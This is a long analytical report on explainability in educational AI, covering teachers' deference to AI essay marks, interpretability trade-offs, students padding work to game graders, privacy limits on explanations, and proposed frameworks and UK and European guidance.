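When the mark was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if it was labelled as AI, which increased their error by 22% after adjustment for their subjects and counties (the raw averages differ by about 14%). When the mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

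The AI label accounts for a small part of the problem. Teachers missed the fair mark by 1.4 points even when they thought a colleague had set the mark they were shown, although they had a list of the right answers. Some may have weighted the five answers differently, and others probably anchored on the 5 they saw. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group marked the work without seeing a mark first. It is also unclear why teachers deferred more to the AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to teachers' belief in the AI's competence, but also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios.

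Some ways of organizing human review of AI output make it less effective. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A college that makes teachers fill in a form for every grade they change may likewise be discouraging changes. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a college that assigns the review to its keenest AI users may miss more of them.

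Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and they want technical standards to refer to research on this bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy the duty, but the evidence that warnings work is modest. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a study outside education, 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

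Having teachers mark first and see the software's mark afterwards seems more promising. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) tested this order with expert graders. Their agreement with the reference marks rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the software alone reached 0.73. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, also notes that marking in parallel with the software avoids anchoring.

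The drawback is that a teacher who marks every essay first saves no time. At ten minutes each, 200 essays take 33 hours. She could mark a random 40 in under seven hours, which would show the college how often she and the software disagree. The software alone would still grade the other 160, so the college should treat those grades as automated, find a legal basis for them and give the students the GDPR's safeguards. English exam boards can't do this for GCSEs and A levels, because Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker.

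### Accurate graders and readable ones

An exam board owes its candidates correct marks and reasons for them. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck see a trade-off between the two, because they think the most accurate grading models are the least interpretable. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026), a paper on predicting student performance, calls the trade-off fundamental to any predictive technique. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) says only that interpretable models often do worse on tasks that demand high accuracy.

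Rudin replies that people often assume this trade-off without checking. Williamson reports that Rudin and other researchers call it a "widely-held myth" that opaque models are always or usually more accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two attempts to measure the trade-off. In the first, opaque models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones across 16 classification tasks from drug research. The second, a study of real policy problems, found no direct trade-off.

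Educational data give Rudin some support. Khalid and colleagues' best readable model beat a neural network on simulated students. In *Predicting Multi-Type Talented Students in Secondary School Using Semi-Supervised Machine Learning* (2025), logistic regression, a readable method, classified 88% of the test cases correctly, about as well as the study's best method. However, a neural network had first converted each input separately into a single number, so a reader can trace how much an input contributed but cannot easily see why a particular value received its number.

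The creators of CAPIRE, a system that models students' progress through university, say that it is both highly accurate and highly interpretable. According to *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), advisers recognized their own informal categories in CAPIRE's student types, such as "good but overwhelmed students". This makes the types plausible and easy to talk about, but it isn't evidence that the predictions are right, since the educators in Swamy and colleagues' study also trusted corrupted explanations.

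All these systems use tabular data, where Rudin's case has always been easier to make than it is for essays. Williamson describes older essay graders that calculate chosen features of the text, sometimes more than a thousand, and combine them in a way that experts can follow completely. Nobody can fully follow how a language model arrives at a grade.

But "accurate" usually means that a grader agrees with human markers, and Williamson explains that developers can improve agreement by including features the exam isn't meant to test, such as length. A grader that is more accurate in this sense may therefore be a worse grader. Experts can find and remove such a feature in a readable model, but in an opaque model they have to look for signs of it.

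The least readable AI graders aren't always accurate. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge (2026) tested three leading AI systems, in the versions current in April, on more than 750 psychology essays from three UK universities. The systems matched the human examiners' broad grade band 35% to 65% of the time, and they undervalued the best essays and overvalued the worst. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often two examiners would agree, and they don't show that a readable grader would do better on the same essays.

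Even a real loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if readable reasons help people catch mistakes. Suppose an opaque early warning model is wrong about 190 of 1,000 students and a readable one about 210. The readable model leaves fewer errors overall if its reasons help students and teachers correct more than 20 errors beyond those they would have corrected with the opaque one, such as a warning based on a late enrolment that was the school's fault. To find the difference in accuracy, a school can ask the supplier to report how the best readable model did on the same data. For essay marking, Williamson describes a compromise in which a neural network extracts features and a readable formula turns them into a mark, although the features themselves may remain obscure.

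### Students who write for the grader

Students need to know what earns marks, and an exam has to measure what they can do. These aims conflict if the grader gives higher marks to longer essays. Once students find out, they will pad their work, and length will no longer distinguish strong students from weak ones. Williamson quotes testing researchers who warned in 2012 that students who know a machine will mark their answers are "very likely" to adapt to it. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck add that explanations can encourage this, because a chart of the features behind a grade also shows students what to aim for.

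The argument depends on the grader rewarding something other than good work. Teachers routinely hand out rubrics, and few people would call it gaming when a student adds evidence because the rubric gives marks for it.

Research on automated scoring shows that this assumption holds for only some systems. Studies of older systems found that candidates could have gained marks by repeating their own text. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a newer system, based on a language model, that scored written answers about how to handle a described situation. Repeating text generally lowered the score. Padding an answer with meaningless sentences didn't help, and short, simple words scored about as well as sophisticated ones.

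The Cambridge researchers found the opposite. All three of their systems gave higher marks for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, and these features affected the systems' marks more than the human examiners' marks. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, since style can influence a reader more in an essay than in a short answer about a workplace problem. An exam board therefore can't assume that a language model is safe from gaming just because another one passed a test.

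One study altered existing answers and the other used essays that students had submitted for their degrees, so neither observed students using these tricks. The studies show which tricks would work, but not how many students would try them if they saw an explanation.

Keeping the grader's features secret is a weak defence against gaming. A student with access to a practice version can submit 800-word and 1,200-word versions of the same essay and compare the marks. Private tutors can run such tests more systematically and sell what they learn. Secrecy then mainly disadvantages students who can't pay, and it delays fixing the grader.

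The one good argument for secrecy is that publication could make a grader that had worked well less reliable. Vocabulary range, for example, may be a fair guide to quality as long as students don't write to score well on it. The exam board should remove such features before it publishes anything, then test the grader on padded and reworded essays to check that the features are gone. If it can't remove them, the grader isn't ready for an important exam.

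Cheating detection is different, because its signals have no educational value. If an exam body announced that its software flags anyone who looks away from the screen for more than five seconds, cheats would keep their glances shorter than that. Yet a candidate accused of cheating has to know what the software recorded to answer the charge. The exam body can withhold the threshold from the public, show it to a regulator, and give the accused candidate the recording and the specific behaviour the charge is based on. Some of this will leak, because accused candidates can talk to next year's candidates, and the exam body would have to accept that or stop using the signal.

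### Why a classmate scored higher

Suppose software gives one student 62 for an essay and her classmate 68, and she asks why his scored higher. The most direct answer would go through his essay and marks. But his essay is his personal data, and the GDPR does not let one person's right to a copy of their data adversely affect the rights of others. In the United States, FERPA's regulations restrict parents to the parts of a shared record that concern their own child.

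In most cases the student can understand her mark without seeing her classmate's essay. If the software applies a fixed rubric, her 62 depends only on her own work, and the college can show her where she lost marks. An examiner can also write a sample answer worth 68 for her to compare with her own. The rejected applicant who scored 64 needs to know that the cut-off was 75, but doesn't need to know who scored 76.

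The conflict is harder to avoid when a student's result depends partly on other students' results. England's 2020 A-level model, for example, relied on teachers' rankings of their students. Telling a student her rank reveals little about anyone else in a class of 20, but in a class of two it reveals the other student's rank.

Averages can also reveal individual marks. If three students average 70, the one who got 62 can work out that the other two got 148 in total. If one of them tells her he got 68, she knows the third got 80.

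The design of some marking software can bring explanation into conflict with privacy. Williamson describes systems that mark a short answer by finding a similar one that a human has already marked. The most faithful explanation of such a mark is another candidate's answer. Disclosing an answer such as "plants need light" is harmless, but a longer answer could identify its author, for instance by mentioning an illness in the family. The exam board could instead name the idea that both answers contain, though this explanation would be less faithful.

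A student who suspects discrimination has the best reason to ask for a comparison. If she thinks the grading software marked her down for her dialect, the college can test this by having the software grade a reworded copy of her essay. But if she alleges that a teacher overrode the software for a male classmate and not for her, someone has to look at both students' files. An independent reviewer could do so, much as a court or data protection authority can under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and tell her whether the college had a good reason for treating them differently. She would have to trust the reviewer, though, because she couldn't check the comparison herself.

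### Disclosures that inform nobody

A college could send a student 12 pages about its AI essay grader and complete every part of a disclosure form, but she might still not know why her essay got 52. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck think the AI Act makes this more likely because it does not specify what level or form of transparency it requires. They expect some institutions to do the minimum and others to disclose too much without improving anyone's understanding.

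A short, clear explanation may leave readers thinking they understand a system better than they do. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overrate their understanding of how things work, which they called the "illusion of explanatory depth". Their participants rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, and lowered those ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

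Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck apply this to AI and warn that a coherent explanation can make people feel they understand a system when they don't. For example, a heatmap over an essay may highlight passages that correlate with high marks for reasons unrelated to good writing. The original experiments support this warning only indirectly, because they tested what people already believed about familiar objects. Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines provides more direct evidence, because people's ratings of the explanations matched their test scores only when the explanations were fully correct. Khosravi and colleagues also cite studies in which explanation techniques helped people understand models less than designers had assumed.

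An accuracy score can mislead students even when it is correct. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an experiment that gave some students accuracy scores for a GPT-4-based grader, which marked their plain-English explanations of code. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80% and for at least 20 student responses to check each model against. If a grader is right about 16 of 20 responses, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A student who reads "80% accurate" doesn't learn how uncertain that figure is or whether the grader marked her own answer correctly.

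At least in Europe, the law conflicts less with short explanations than it seems to, because the GDPR itself requires information to be concise and intelligible. A college that sends a student a 12-page document might breach that requirement. Long documents are still useful to outside experts, so the college can publish the full version and send the student one page.

It should then test the page, for example by giving it to 20 students and asking them which change would have raised the mark, what the software did not consider, and who can correct a mistake. If most of them get these wrong, the page needs rewriting, even if they said it was clear. Regulators could ask for the results of such tests along with the text of the notice. Rozenblit and Keil's method could also help teachers, who may notice what they don't understand about a warning if they have to explain it in their own words before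 acting on it.

### Which conflicts better procedure would remove

Legal compliance conflicts with students' understanding only because of poor procedure, since European law does not require notices that nobody can follow and such notices don't benefit students. The conflict over teachers signing off on the software's grades is also mostly procedural. A college can pay teachers to mark work before they see the software's grade, or it can admit that the software decided the grade and give students the rights that follow. The college may dislike the cost of both options, but students' interests don't conflict with each other.

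Accuracy and readability may not conflict in a given case, and a school can find out by testing a readable model on its own data. If the readable model does clearly worse, which is most likely with essays, the two principles do conflict, and someone has to decide how many more wrong marks to accept so that students can check the reasons for their marks.

Gaming is a procedural problem in marking, because an exam board can fix or reject a grader that rewards padding. In cheating detection it is a conflict of principle, because anything that helps an innocent candidate answer an accusation may also help others cheat. Classmates' privacy raises a conflict of principle in fewer cases, mainly in small classes and complaints about unequal treatment, where the information a student needs to check her grade is about someone else.

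## The case for a common vocabulary and common guidelines

A common standard could not settle conflicts of principle, such as how much of its cheating detector an exam body should reveal. Supporters of a standard mostly have more basic problems in mind. Altukhi and Pradhan describe demands from researchers for a unified framework that would settle the terminology and make AI in education comply with transparency and accountability. The argument for one needs four premises:

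1. Researchers, suppliers and lawmakers use the main words inconsistently.
2. This does harm: researchers can't compare studies, schools can't specify what they are buying, and students can't tell what anyone owes them.
3. A common vocabulary and common guidelines would reduce that harm.
4. Education differs enough from other fields to need its own.

Someone who accepts everything except the claim about education should want schools to use the same standard as banks and hospitals.

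### Loose words and contradictory advice

Kieser and colleagues inadvertently provided an example of inconsistent terminology. They warn in their chapter that people often use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. They then attribute a definition of explainability to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, and present a scheme by Lipton with explainability as the umbrella term. After publication, they added two footnotes to correct these errors, because Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability, which is also Lipton's umbrella term. Altukhi and Pradhan cite the same 2017 paper for interpretability, so before the correction, a reader of both works would have seen the same source cited for definitions of two different terms.

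A sceptic could reply that none of this mattered. The chapter's worked example of an early warning system makes the same point whichever word is the umbrella term, and several of Altukhi and Pradhan's 15 definitions are nearly identical. Most fields tolerate loosely defined terms because readers can work out the meaning from context.

In their review, Gunasekara and Saarela compare observed variables, such as whether a student answered a quiz, with latent variables such as motivation, which software can only infer. They say observed variables are typically easier to understand, but later conclude that latent variables are easier to explain to experts in the field, so a dashboard designer could take opposite advice from the review.

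A teacher knows what "reads actively" means but may have no idea how software derived it from a log of clicks, whereas "answered the quiz" is recorded directly in the log. In Bellas and colleagues' terms, the label "reads actively" is understandable, while a model that uses quiz answers directly is more interpretable. Having separate words for the two ideas lets a designer see the drawback of each choice. Researchers may usually understand one another, but imprecise terms can change what a finding means.

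### Documented harm and assumed harm

The harm to research is the best documented. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, cites researchers who identified close to a hundred metrics for explanations. They found papers using the same name for different measurements and different names for the same property. If one paper reports a fidelity of 0.9 after deleting inputs, and another reports 0.8 after comparing the model with a simpler imitation, readers cannot tell from the numbers which explanation is more faithful.

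Swamy and colleagues measured how similar explanations were across nine courses. LIME's explanations for different courses had similar top ten features, but their full feature rankings showed no significant correlation. Whether LIME counts as consistent across courses therefore depends on the measure.

Swamy and colleagues reported both measures, so readers didn't have to guess. Careful reporting can prevent much confusion even without agreed terms, but it can't help a reviewer who wants to pool 50 studies when hardly any two measured the same thing.

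*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) claims more broadly that the lack of agreed terms has made findings difficult to transfer. Studies differ, for example, on what counts as an action and where the AI system ends and its interface begins. The claim is plausible, but the paper uses it to support its own catalogue of terms, and its examples show differing usage rather than failed comparisons.

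The evidence about schools is thinner. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) reports that researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, found ambiguity about what transparency means for educational technology, including which information suppliers should make available and how. *Opening the Book* (Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur, 2025) offers buyers a rubric in response. The ambiguity is a documented problem, but that does not show that a school bought the wrong product because of it.

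Some buyers manage without an agreed vocabulary because their demands don't depend on what "interpretability" means. According to Education Week (2026), New York City's public schools require suppliers to disclose what their AI tools can do, forbid them from training models on student data, and want enough transparency to explain the tools to families. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to keep a person involved when AI helps with grading or discipline, and to assess whether a tool improves students' performance.

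The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* points to a different cause of bad purchases. Thousands of US school districts negotiate separately with suppliers, often without the expertise to assess claims about accuracy or bias. This is a better argument for common guidelines than for a common vocabulary. A glossary wouldn't supply the missing expertise, but guidelines might, because a few specialists could decide once what to ask suppliers and what minimum evidence to require, and a district with no statistician could copy those requirements into its contract.

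The harm to students from the lack of a common vocabulary is mostly assumed. Altukhi and Pradhan write that the absence of standard definitions leads to "confusion", but they reviewed papers and did not measure whether anyone was confused. A shared definition of "explanation" would also not change the legal rules about who is entitled to one.

Vague legal wording can still hurt people. It is partly why CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, spent years in court. The AI Act could produce similar disputes. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Act's rules so abstract that it is hard to derive specific measures of explainability from them. But a definition agreed on by education researchers would not bind a court.

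### One standard for many readers

Altukhi and Pradhan, citing Farrow, describe AI systems in education as socio-technical, meaning that they combine software with people and institutions. If so, a system's explicability depends on the audience, and a standard can't demand a fixed amount of it. An explanation that satisfies a statistician auditing an essay grader will confuse the student, and one written for the student will give the statistician too little to check, so a standard set between the two may suit neither.

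The socio-technical view also implies that people need more than an explanation of the model. A parent could understand the early warning formula perfectly and still not know who decided which score triggers a warning, or whether the school has a tutor to offer.

Khosravi and colleagues agree that what counts as an adequate explanation "will vary drastically" between a researcher, a teacher, a parent and a student. One of their examples is software that records nursing students' actions in a simulated emergency and comments on them. Its rules include how often the team should check the patient's vital signs. Educators wanted to see and adjust these rules, for instance to be more lenient with first-year students. The students didn't feel in a position to change them, but they appreciated learning what the exercise was meant to achieve.

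A standard could cope with this by fixing the questions and leaving the answers to vary:

- Who is the explanation for, and what should they be able to do with it?
- Which data and rules produced the output, and compared with what?
- How certain is the output in this particular case?
- What does the explanation leave out?
- Who can correct a mistake?

The question about certainty reflects Kieser and colleagues' point that a teacher can't tell from an average false-alarm rate how certain the system is about a particular student.

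An educator who asks about the rules in the nursing software would get the time limit and a way to change it. A student who asks might be told that nurses have to keep checking a patient whose condition is getting worse. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend something similar for evaluating explanations. They reject a universal benchmark but want every evaluation to specify the task, the people involved, the criteria for success and the trade-offs.

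Fixed questions are not enough by themselves. A supplier could complete the form by writing "teachers" as the audience and "insight" as the purpose, without helping anyone. At a minimum, someone also has to test each version of the explanation on its intended readers, and versions for different readers must not contradict each other. For example, the student's version can omit the weights that the auditor sees, but it can't give missed assignments as the reason if the auditor's version shows that late enrolment counted for more in the same comparison.

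### Whether the methods are ready

A standard could also lock schools into methods that don't work well enough yet. When Swamy and colleagues explained predictions for online courses in geomatics and numerical analysis, LIME treated starting quizzes early as a sign of success, and SHAP as a sign of failure. Both methods fit any reasonable definition of feature attribution, so agreeing on the definition would not help a lecturer decide what to tell students. Requiring SHAP would make schools' explanations more alike without guaranteeing that they were right.

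Moshkovitz and colleagues provide figures on how unsettled the field is. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explanations and only 11% included a user study. The percentages are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' on only 88% of a sample of 25 answers.

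They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, trying 16 different techniques between them, and 18 said they chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them at least moderately.

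Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field can lay foundations before it replaces its broken methods, because foundations can be goals and tests for methods that nobody has invented yet, rather than theorems about today's methods. They also reject a comparison with deep learning, where engineers found what worked before theorists could explain it. Those engineers could see predictions improving, whereas XAI has no clear signal of progress. This is a good defence of a standard that sets goals and tests, but it doesn't support one that names an approved tool.

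The tests are still in dispute, since an explanation method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to find out whether a good score on an automatic test predicts that people will do a particular task better. Until this is known, a standard should require suppliers to state which test they ran and the result, without setting a pass mark.

### What is different about education

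Khosravi and colleagues argue that education has distinctive needs in addition to the concerns about accuracy, fairness and privacy it shares with other fields. Explanations can help learners monitor and reflect on their own learning. Data about learning are noisy at many levels, and a flawed system may teach misconceptions or encourage students to game it.

Noisy data and attempts to game the system do little to distinguish education from other fields. A blood test can be wrong, just as a correct answer can be a lucky guess, and loan applicants have as much reason to study a lender's criteria as students have to study a grader's.

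The argument from self-reflection is much better, because in a school the explanation can be part of the teaching. Khosravi and colleagues describe RiPPLE, a platform on which students write practice questions and review each other's work. It recommends questions and can show students its estimate of their competence in each topic. In a randomized experiment, adding this display to the recommendations appeared to increase engagement. But some students reported that they avoided questions they were unsure of to keep their rating from falling. They understood the display but drew a conclusion from it that was bad for their learning, a problem that tests of fidelity and comprehension would not have detected.

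Software's mistakes about a student can similarly affect her learning if she believes them. A student who believes software that overestimates her grasp of fractions may stop practising and do badly in the exam. By contrast, if a bank underestimates an applicant's income, believing the estimate does not make the applicant poorer.

These are reasons for education to have its own tests, but not its own vocabulary. The GDPR and the AI Act apply across sectors, so a college that adopted an education-specific definition of "explanation" would still have to meet the legal one. Separate definitions would also add more meanings to words that already have too many.

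A general law can accommodate the specifics of education. Kieser and colleagues ask for finer categories of educational AI in the AI Act because they fear that the Act's obligations will hold back low-stakes tools that support individual learning. The European Commission's draft guidelines already partly do this by excluding some practice tools, without redefining the Act's terms for schools.

### Definitions, tests and duties

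Shared definitions are worth having if education borrows them from general standards such as those of ISO/IEC. Nobody needs to enforce a single meaning for each word. Kieser and colleagues' second footnote explains in a few sentences how their terms correspond to Lipton's, and a paper or contract that did the same would avoid most misunderstandings. The benefit is modest, because differences in wording cause only part of the problem.

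The case for shared tests is stronger, because failed comparisons are the best-documented harm and researchers can agree on a test before any method does well on it. An exam body choosing between two essay graders could have both suppliers run the same test on the same essays, instead of relying on whichever score each supplier picked. For tutoring software, education researchers should add a test of whether students who see the explanation learn more than students who don't.

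Shared duties are the hardest to achieve, because legislators have already set different duties, which a code of practice for education can't override. Yet duties matter most to a student with a wrong grade. Her college could define every term correctly and use a grading system that did well in every evaluation, but her grade would stay wrong until someone was responsible for finding the mistake.

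Schools can create some of these duties through contracts, as New York City does when it requires disclosure. A common clause could make the school accountable to the student for finding the cause of a mistake and require the supplier to hand over the records the school needs to find it. A supplier might refuse the clause to one small district, but would find it much harder to refuse if thousands of districts used the same wording.

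## Frameworks and standards that have been proposed

Researchers have published at least five frameworks for explainable AI in education since 2022, and regulators and standards bodies are working on their own rules. The researchers describe in some detail what a good explanation looks like, but are much vaguer about how good it has to be. None of them reports a trial of a framework in a school.

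### Frameworks for developers

Khosravi and colleagues designed the XAI-ED framework for people who build or study educational software. A design team works through six aspects of its product: the people who need explanations, the benefits to each group, the way the system presents explanations, the type of model, the design process and the likely pitfalls. Their most specific advice is about pitfalls. They recommend that developers start with a simple, readable model and make it more complex in steps, measuring accuracy and interpretability each time. The team has to decide for itself how much extra accuracy would justify a less readable model.

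Four case studies illustrate the framework, including the nursing simulation software and RiPPLE, the platform where students review each other's practice questions. RiPPLE flags reviews that look shallow or repetitive and explains why. About 35% of the students it flags revise their review, and the rest submit it anyway.

FUMA gives hints to students who are exploring a simulation or an educational game. Students can open an explanation of why they received a hint and how the software inferred that they weren't learning much. In an evaluation, these explanations helped less conscientious students learn but didn't help more conscientious ones.

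AcaWriter is the closest of the four to an essay grader, although it gives no marks. It uses rules to label sentences that make a recognized move in academic writing, such as contrasting an idea with earlier research, and it points out missing moves. A notice warns students that it doesn't understand writing the way people do. Students with access to it revised more and included more of these moves, but that doesn't necessarily mean they wrote better essays.

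These results come from real students using working software, and no later proposal has anything comparable. But they are evidence about four systems rather than about the XAI-ED framework, which members of the team used to describe systems they had already studied. Testing the framework would require comparing teams that designed explanations with it to teams that designed them without it.

Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Multi-Modal XAI Framework for Trustworthy Higher Education Applications*, propose a much narrower framework, a web application that explains predictions about at-risk students to university educators. An educator enters a student's data and sees the estimated chances of passing, failing and dropping out. A language model of the educator's choice writes a paragraph about the prediction, LIME and SHAP produce charts, and a method called Anchors gives if-then rules. The design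 draws on affordance theory, which concerns what people think an object lets them do.

Offering explanations in several forms makes sense, since some educators prefer text to charts, but educators may then see contradictory reasons. Swamy and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP selected very different inputs for the same courses. Altukhi and Pradhan cite that group's work for the claim that such methods give educators insight, but they don't explain what an educator should do when the LIME and SHAP charts disagree.

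Their paper describes work in progress. They plan to ask educators about usability, trust and explanation quality, then revise the application. They may also score the paragraphs for coherence, relevance and interpretability, but a fluent paragraph that misdescribes the model could score well on all three. The application needs structured data, such as grades and attendance, so it couldn't explain an essay grader without major changes.

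### Lists and scores for judging a system

Bellas and colleagues wrote their 2025 report as a working group of the European Digital Education Hub, an online community that the European Commission funds. The report reflects only its authors' views and binds nobody. One of its tools is a list of features that a school can use to judge an explanation quickly:

| Feature | What the school should look for |
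|---|---|
| Clarity | Plain language, with more detail for those who want it |
| Relevance | A link to the student's course and a practical next step |
| Specificity | The data and type of model, and how uncertain the output is |
| Traceability | The person or organization responsible, a contact, and a log that an auditor can check |
| Consistency | Similar explanations for similar cases, and no contradictions between the short and long versions |

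A school should copy the descriptions in the original, not the labels, because the two parts of "relevance" have the labels that belong to "clarity". The list also omits fidelity, which is a bigger problem, because a dashboard that gave missed assignments as the reason for every warning, whatever the real reason, could pass.

The other tool is a taxonomy, adapted from work by Kesari and colleagues, that helps a school specify the type of explanation it wants along four dimensions. Scope is the choice between global and local explanations, and depth is the choice between a full account and a short selection of reasons. The alternatives dimension separates contrastive explanations (why the essay got 52 and not 68) from those that only give the reasons for the 52. Flow separates if-then rules from patterns, such as a tendency for essays with more sources to score higher. A contract that specified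 "a local, selective, contrastive explanation" would be much more precise than one that specified transparency, though the supplier would probably need the glossary to understand the terms.

The report applies its ideas to three invented cases. In one, a university's essay grader gives lower marks to students from diverse linguistic backgrounds. Bellas and colleagues recommend that the university stop using it, involve staff and students in a review, and get explanations from the supplier. The supplier could randomize one feature, such as vocabulary range, to find out how much the grader depends on it.

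Another case concerns Emil, a 16-year-old who fails a history project because software has flagged it as AI-generated. The report comes close to a numerical standard here, but it misinterprets recall when it warns that a detector with 99% recall may wrongly accuse one student in 100. Recall is the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches, so a detector with 99% recall misses one AI-written essay in 100. Recall doesn't measure wrongful accusations, since a detector that flagged every essay, including every honest one, would have 100% recall. To protect Emil, a school would have to limit the false positive rate, which is the share of honest essays that the software flags.

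*Designing Understandable and Fair AI for Learning* (2026) presents PEARL, a framework that turns principles into a score. The name stands for pedagogical personalization, explainability and engagement, attribution and accountability, representation and reflection, and localized learner agency. For attribution and accountability, a system must keep records that link each output to the student's work and the model version, so that the school can trace and reverse a mistake. Learner agency includes letting students choose how detailed an explanation they get.

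For each principle, evaluators rate a system from 1 to 5 on several criteria, then convert the ratings to a mark out of 20. The PEARL team gave its own prototype tutor 77 out of 100, using simulated cases. It also showed example conversations with the tutor to 17 people, who rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and for suiting the learner's level, and the learner's control about 3.5. The team acknowledges that nobody used the tutor in a classroom and that nobody has yet checked whether two evaluators would give the same system the same score.

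A total out of 100 can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on four principles and nothing for accountability would score 80, three points more than the prototype. PEARL has no pass mark, overall or for any one principle, although the PEARL paper suggests that schools use the score to decide whether a system is ready.

The published excerpt of the scoring rubric covers explainability and engagement. It has three criteria, which assess whether explanations are clear, motivate learners, and suit different audiences. A false explanation could earn the top rating on all three. This emphasis is deliberate and reflects the view that learners benefit more from useful feedback than from an account of how the model works. That is reasonable for a practice exercise, but the score needs a criterion for fidelity when a student wants to dispute a mark.

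### A compliance strategy for automated grading

Of the five research proposals, only Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck's is specifically about grading. Their proposal, published in June 2026, covers design and purchase, daily use, monitoring and appeals. It includes a test of fidelity, which the other proposals lack. Before launch, an institution should alter features of essays and check that the explanations change accordingly. It should also ask educators whether the explanations fit the rubric, and rehearse its response to a student who requests information.

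People see different information depending on their role. Students get the two factors that most influenced their grade, one suggestion tied to the rubric, and a link to the appeals procedure. Teachers get a mark for each criterion, the model's confidence, and patterns across the class. They can also override a grade and record why. Administrators get figures for the whole system, with logs that an auditor can inspect.

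Separate versions of an explanation have to be consistent, and the samples show how easily they can conflict. Evidence is worth 20 points out of 100 in the student's sample but 30% in the teacher's. The two samples may not describe the same essay, but a school that issued both for one assignment would be giving students and teachers different accounts of the rubric. That would violate the European Digital Education Hub's ban on contradictory versions.

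The strategy lists what institutions should monitor: how many grades come with an explanation, how often teachers override grades, how groups of students compare, and how appeals turn out. It doesn't set levels at which anyone has to act. In the sample dashboard for administrators, the software has graded 4,847 essays and agrees with human markers 91% of the time. Teachers intervened in 6.1% of grades, up from 3.8% the semester before. The rise could mean that the software got worse or that teachers became more careful.

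The figures are more informative together. If the 91% is typical, human markers would disagree with the software on about 436 essays, but teachers intervened in only about 296, so at least 140 questionable grades would have gone through. A school could set a threshold for this gap, for example by suspending the software in any subject where it exceeded 2% of essays. The dashboard's gap is about 2.9%. The 2% is arbitrary, but a school can defend or revise it, unlike an instruction to "monitor override rates".

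Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck acknowledge that their study isn't empirical and that smaller institutions may struggle to pay for the monitoring. They suggest shared templates and starting with the highest-risk systems. A school that follows the strategy should check its legal references, since one passage places the AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights in Article 29 instead of Article 27. The EU also postponed the high-risk rules a few weeks after the paper came out, so the paper doesn't include the new deadlines.

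### The UK's guidance and its future code

In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance applies to every sector and distinguishes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, the people responsible, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on the person. *Part 2* explains how to choose among them and present them to the person affected. A school that followed the guidance could tell a student why an AI system gave her a mark of 52 and whom to ask for a review.

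According to *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the ICO's guidance is good practice and not a statutory code, so following it is optional. The ICO has had the guidance under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and warns that it may change.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which went out for consultation in spring 2026, is more demanding but covers fewer cases, since it applies to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) quotes the main requirement, that people can "meaningfully understand the decision and the specific aspects of their case that influenced it". Repeating the organization's privacy notice isn't enough. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that organizations should also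 avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms, particularly when writing for children.

The ICO now has to write a code that will have more force than either text. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* (2026) records that regulations requiring the code and guidance on children's data took effect on 12 May 2026. Once the code is final, courts must take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO must have regard to it in enforcement decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code is meant to cover the use of personal data in AI as well as automated decisions, so it could apply to AI graders whose marks a teacher reviews. The draft guidance mostly leaves these graders out.

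In August the draft guidance that will inform the code was still not final, and an independent panel has to consider the code before it goes to Parliament. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) forecast publication later in 2026. The ICO lists the code's development among its work for 2026/27, so it could slip into next year.

### European instruments and certificates

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a general treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It also plans a legal instrument specifically on AI in education, for which it produced a preparatory study the same year. The instrument's form will matter as much as its content, because a convention binds the countries that ratify it, while a recommendation only advises governments. Until the organization adopts a text, the instrument creates no duties for schools or rights for students.

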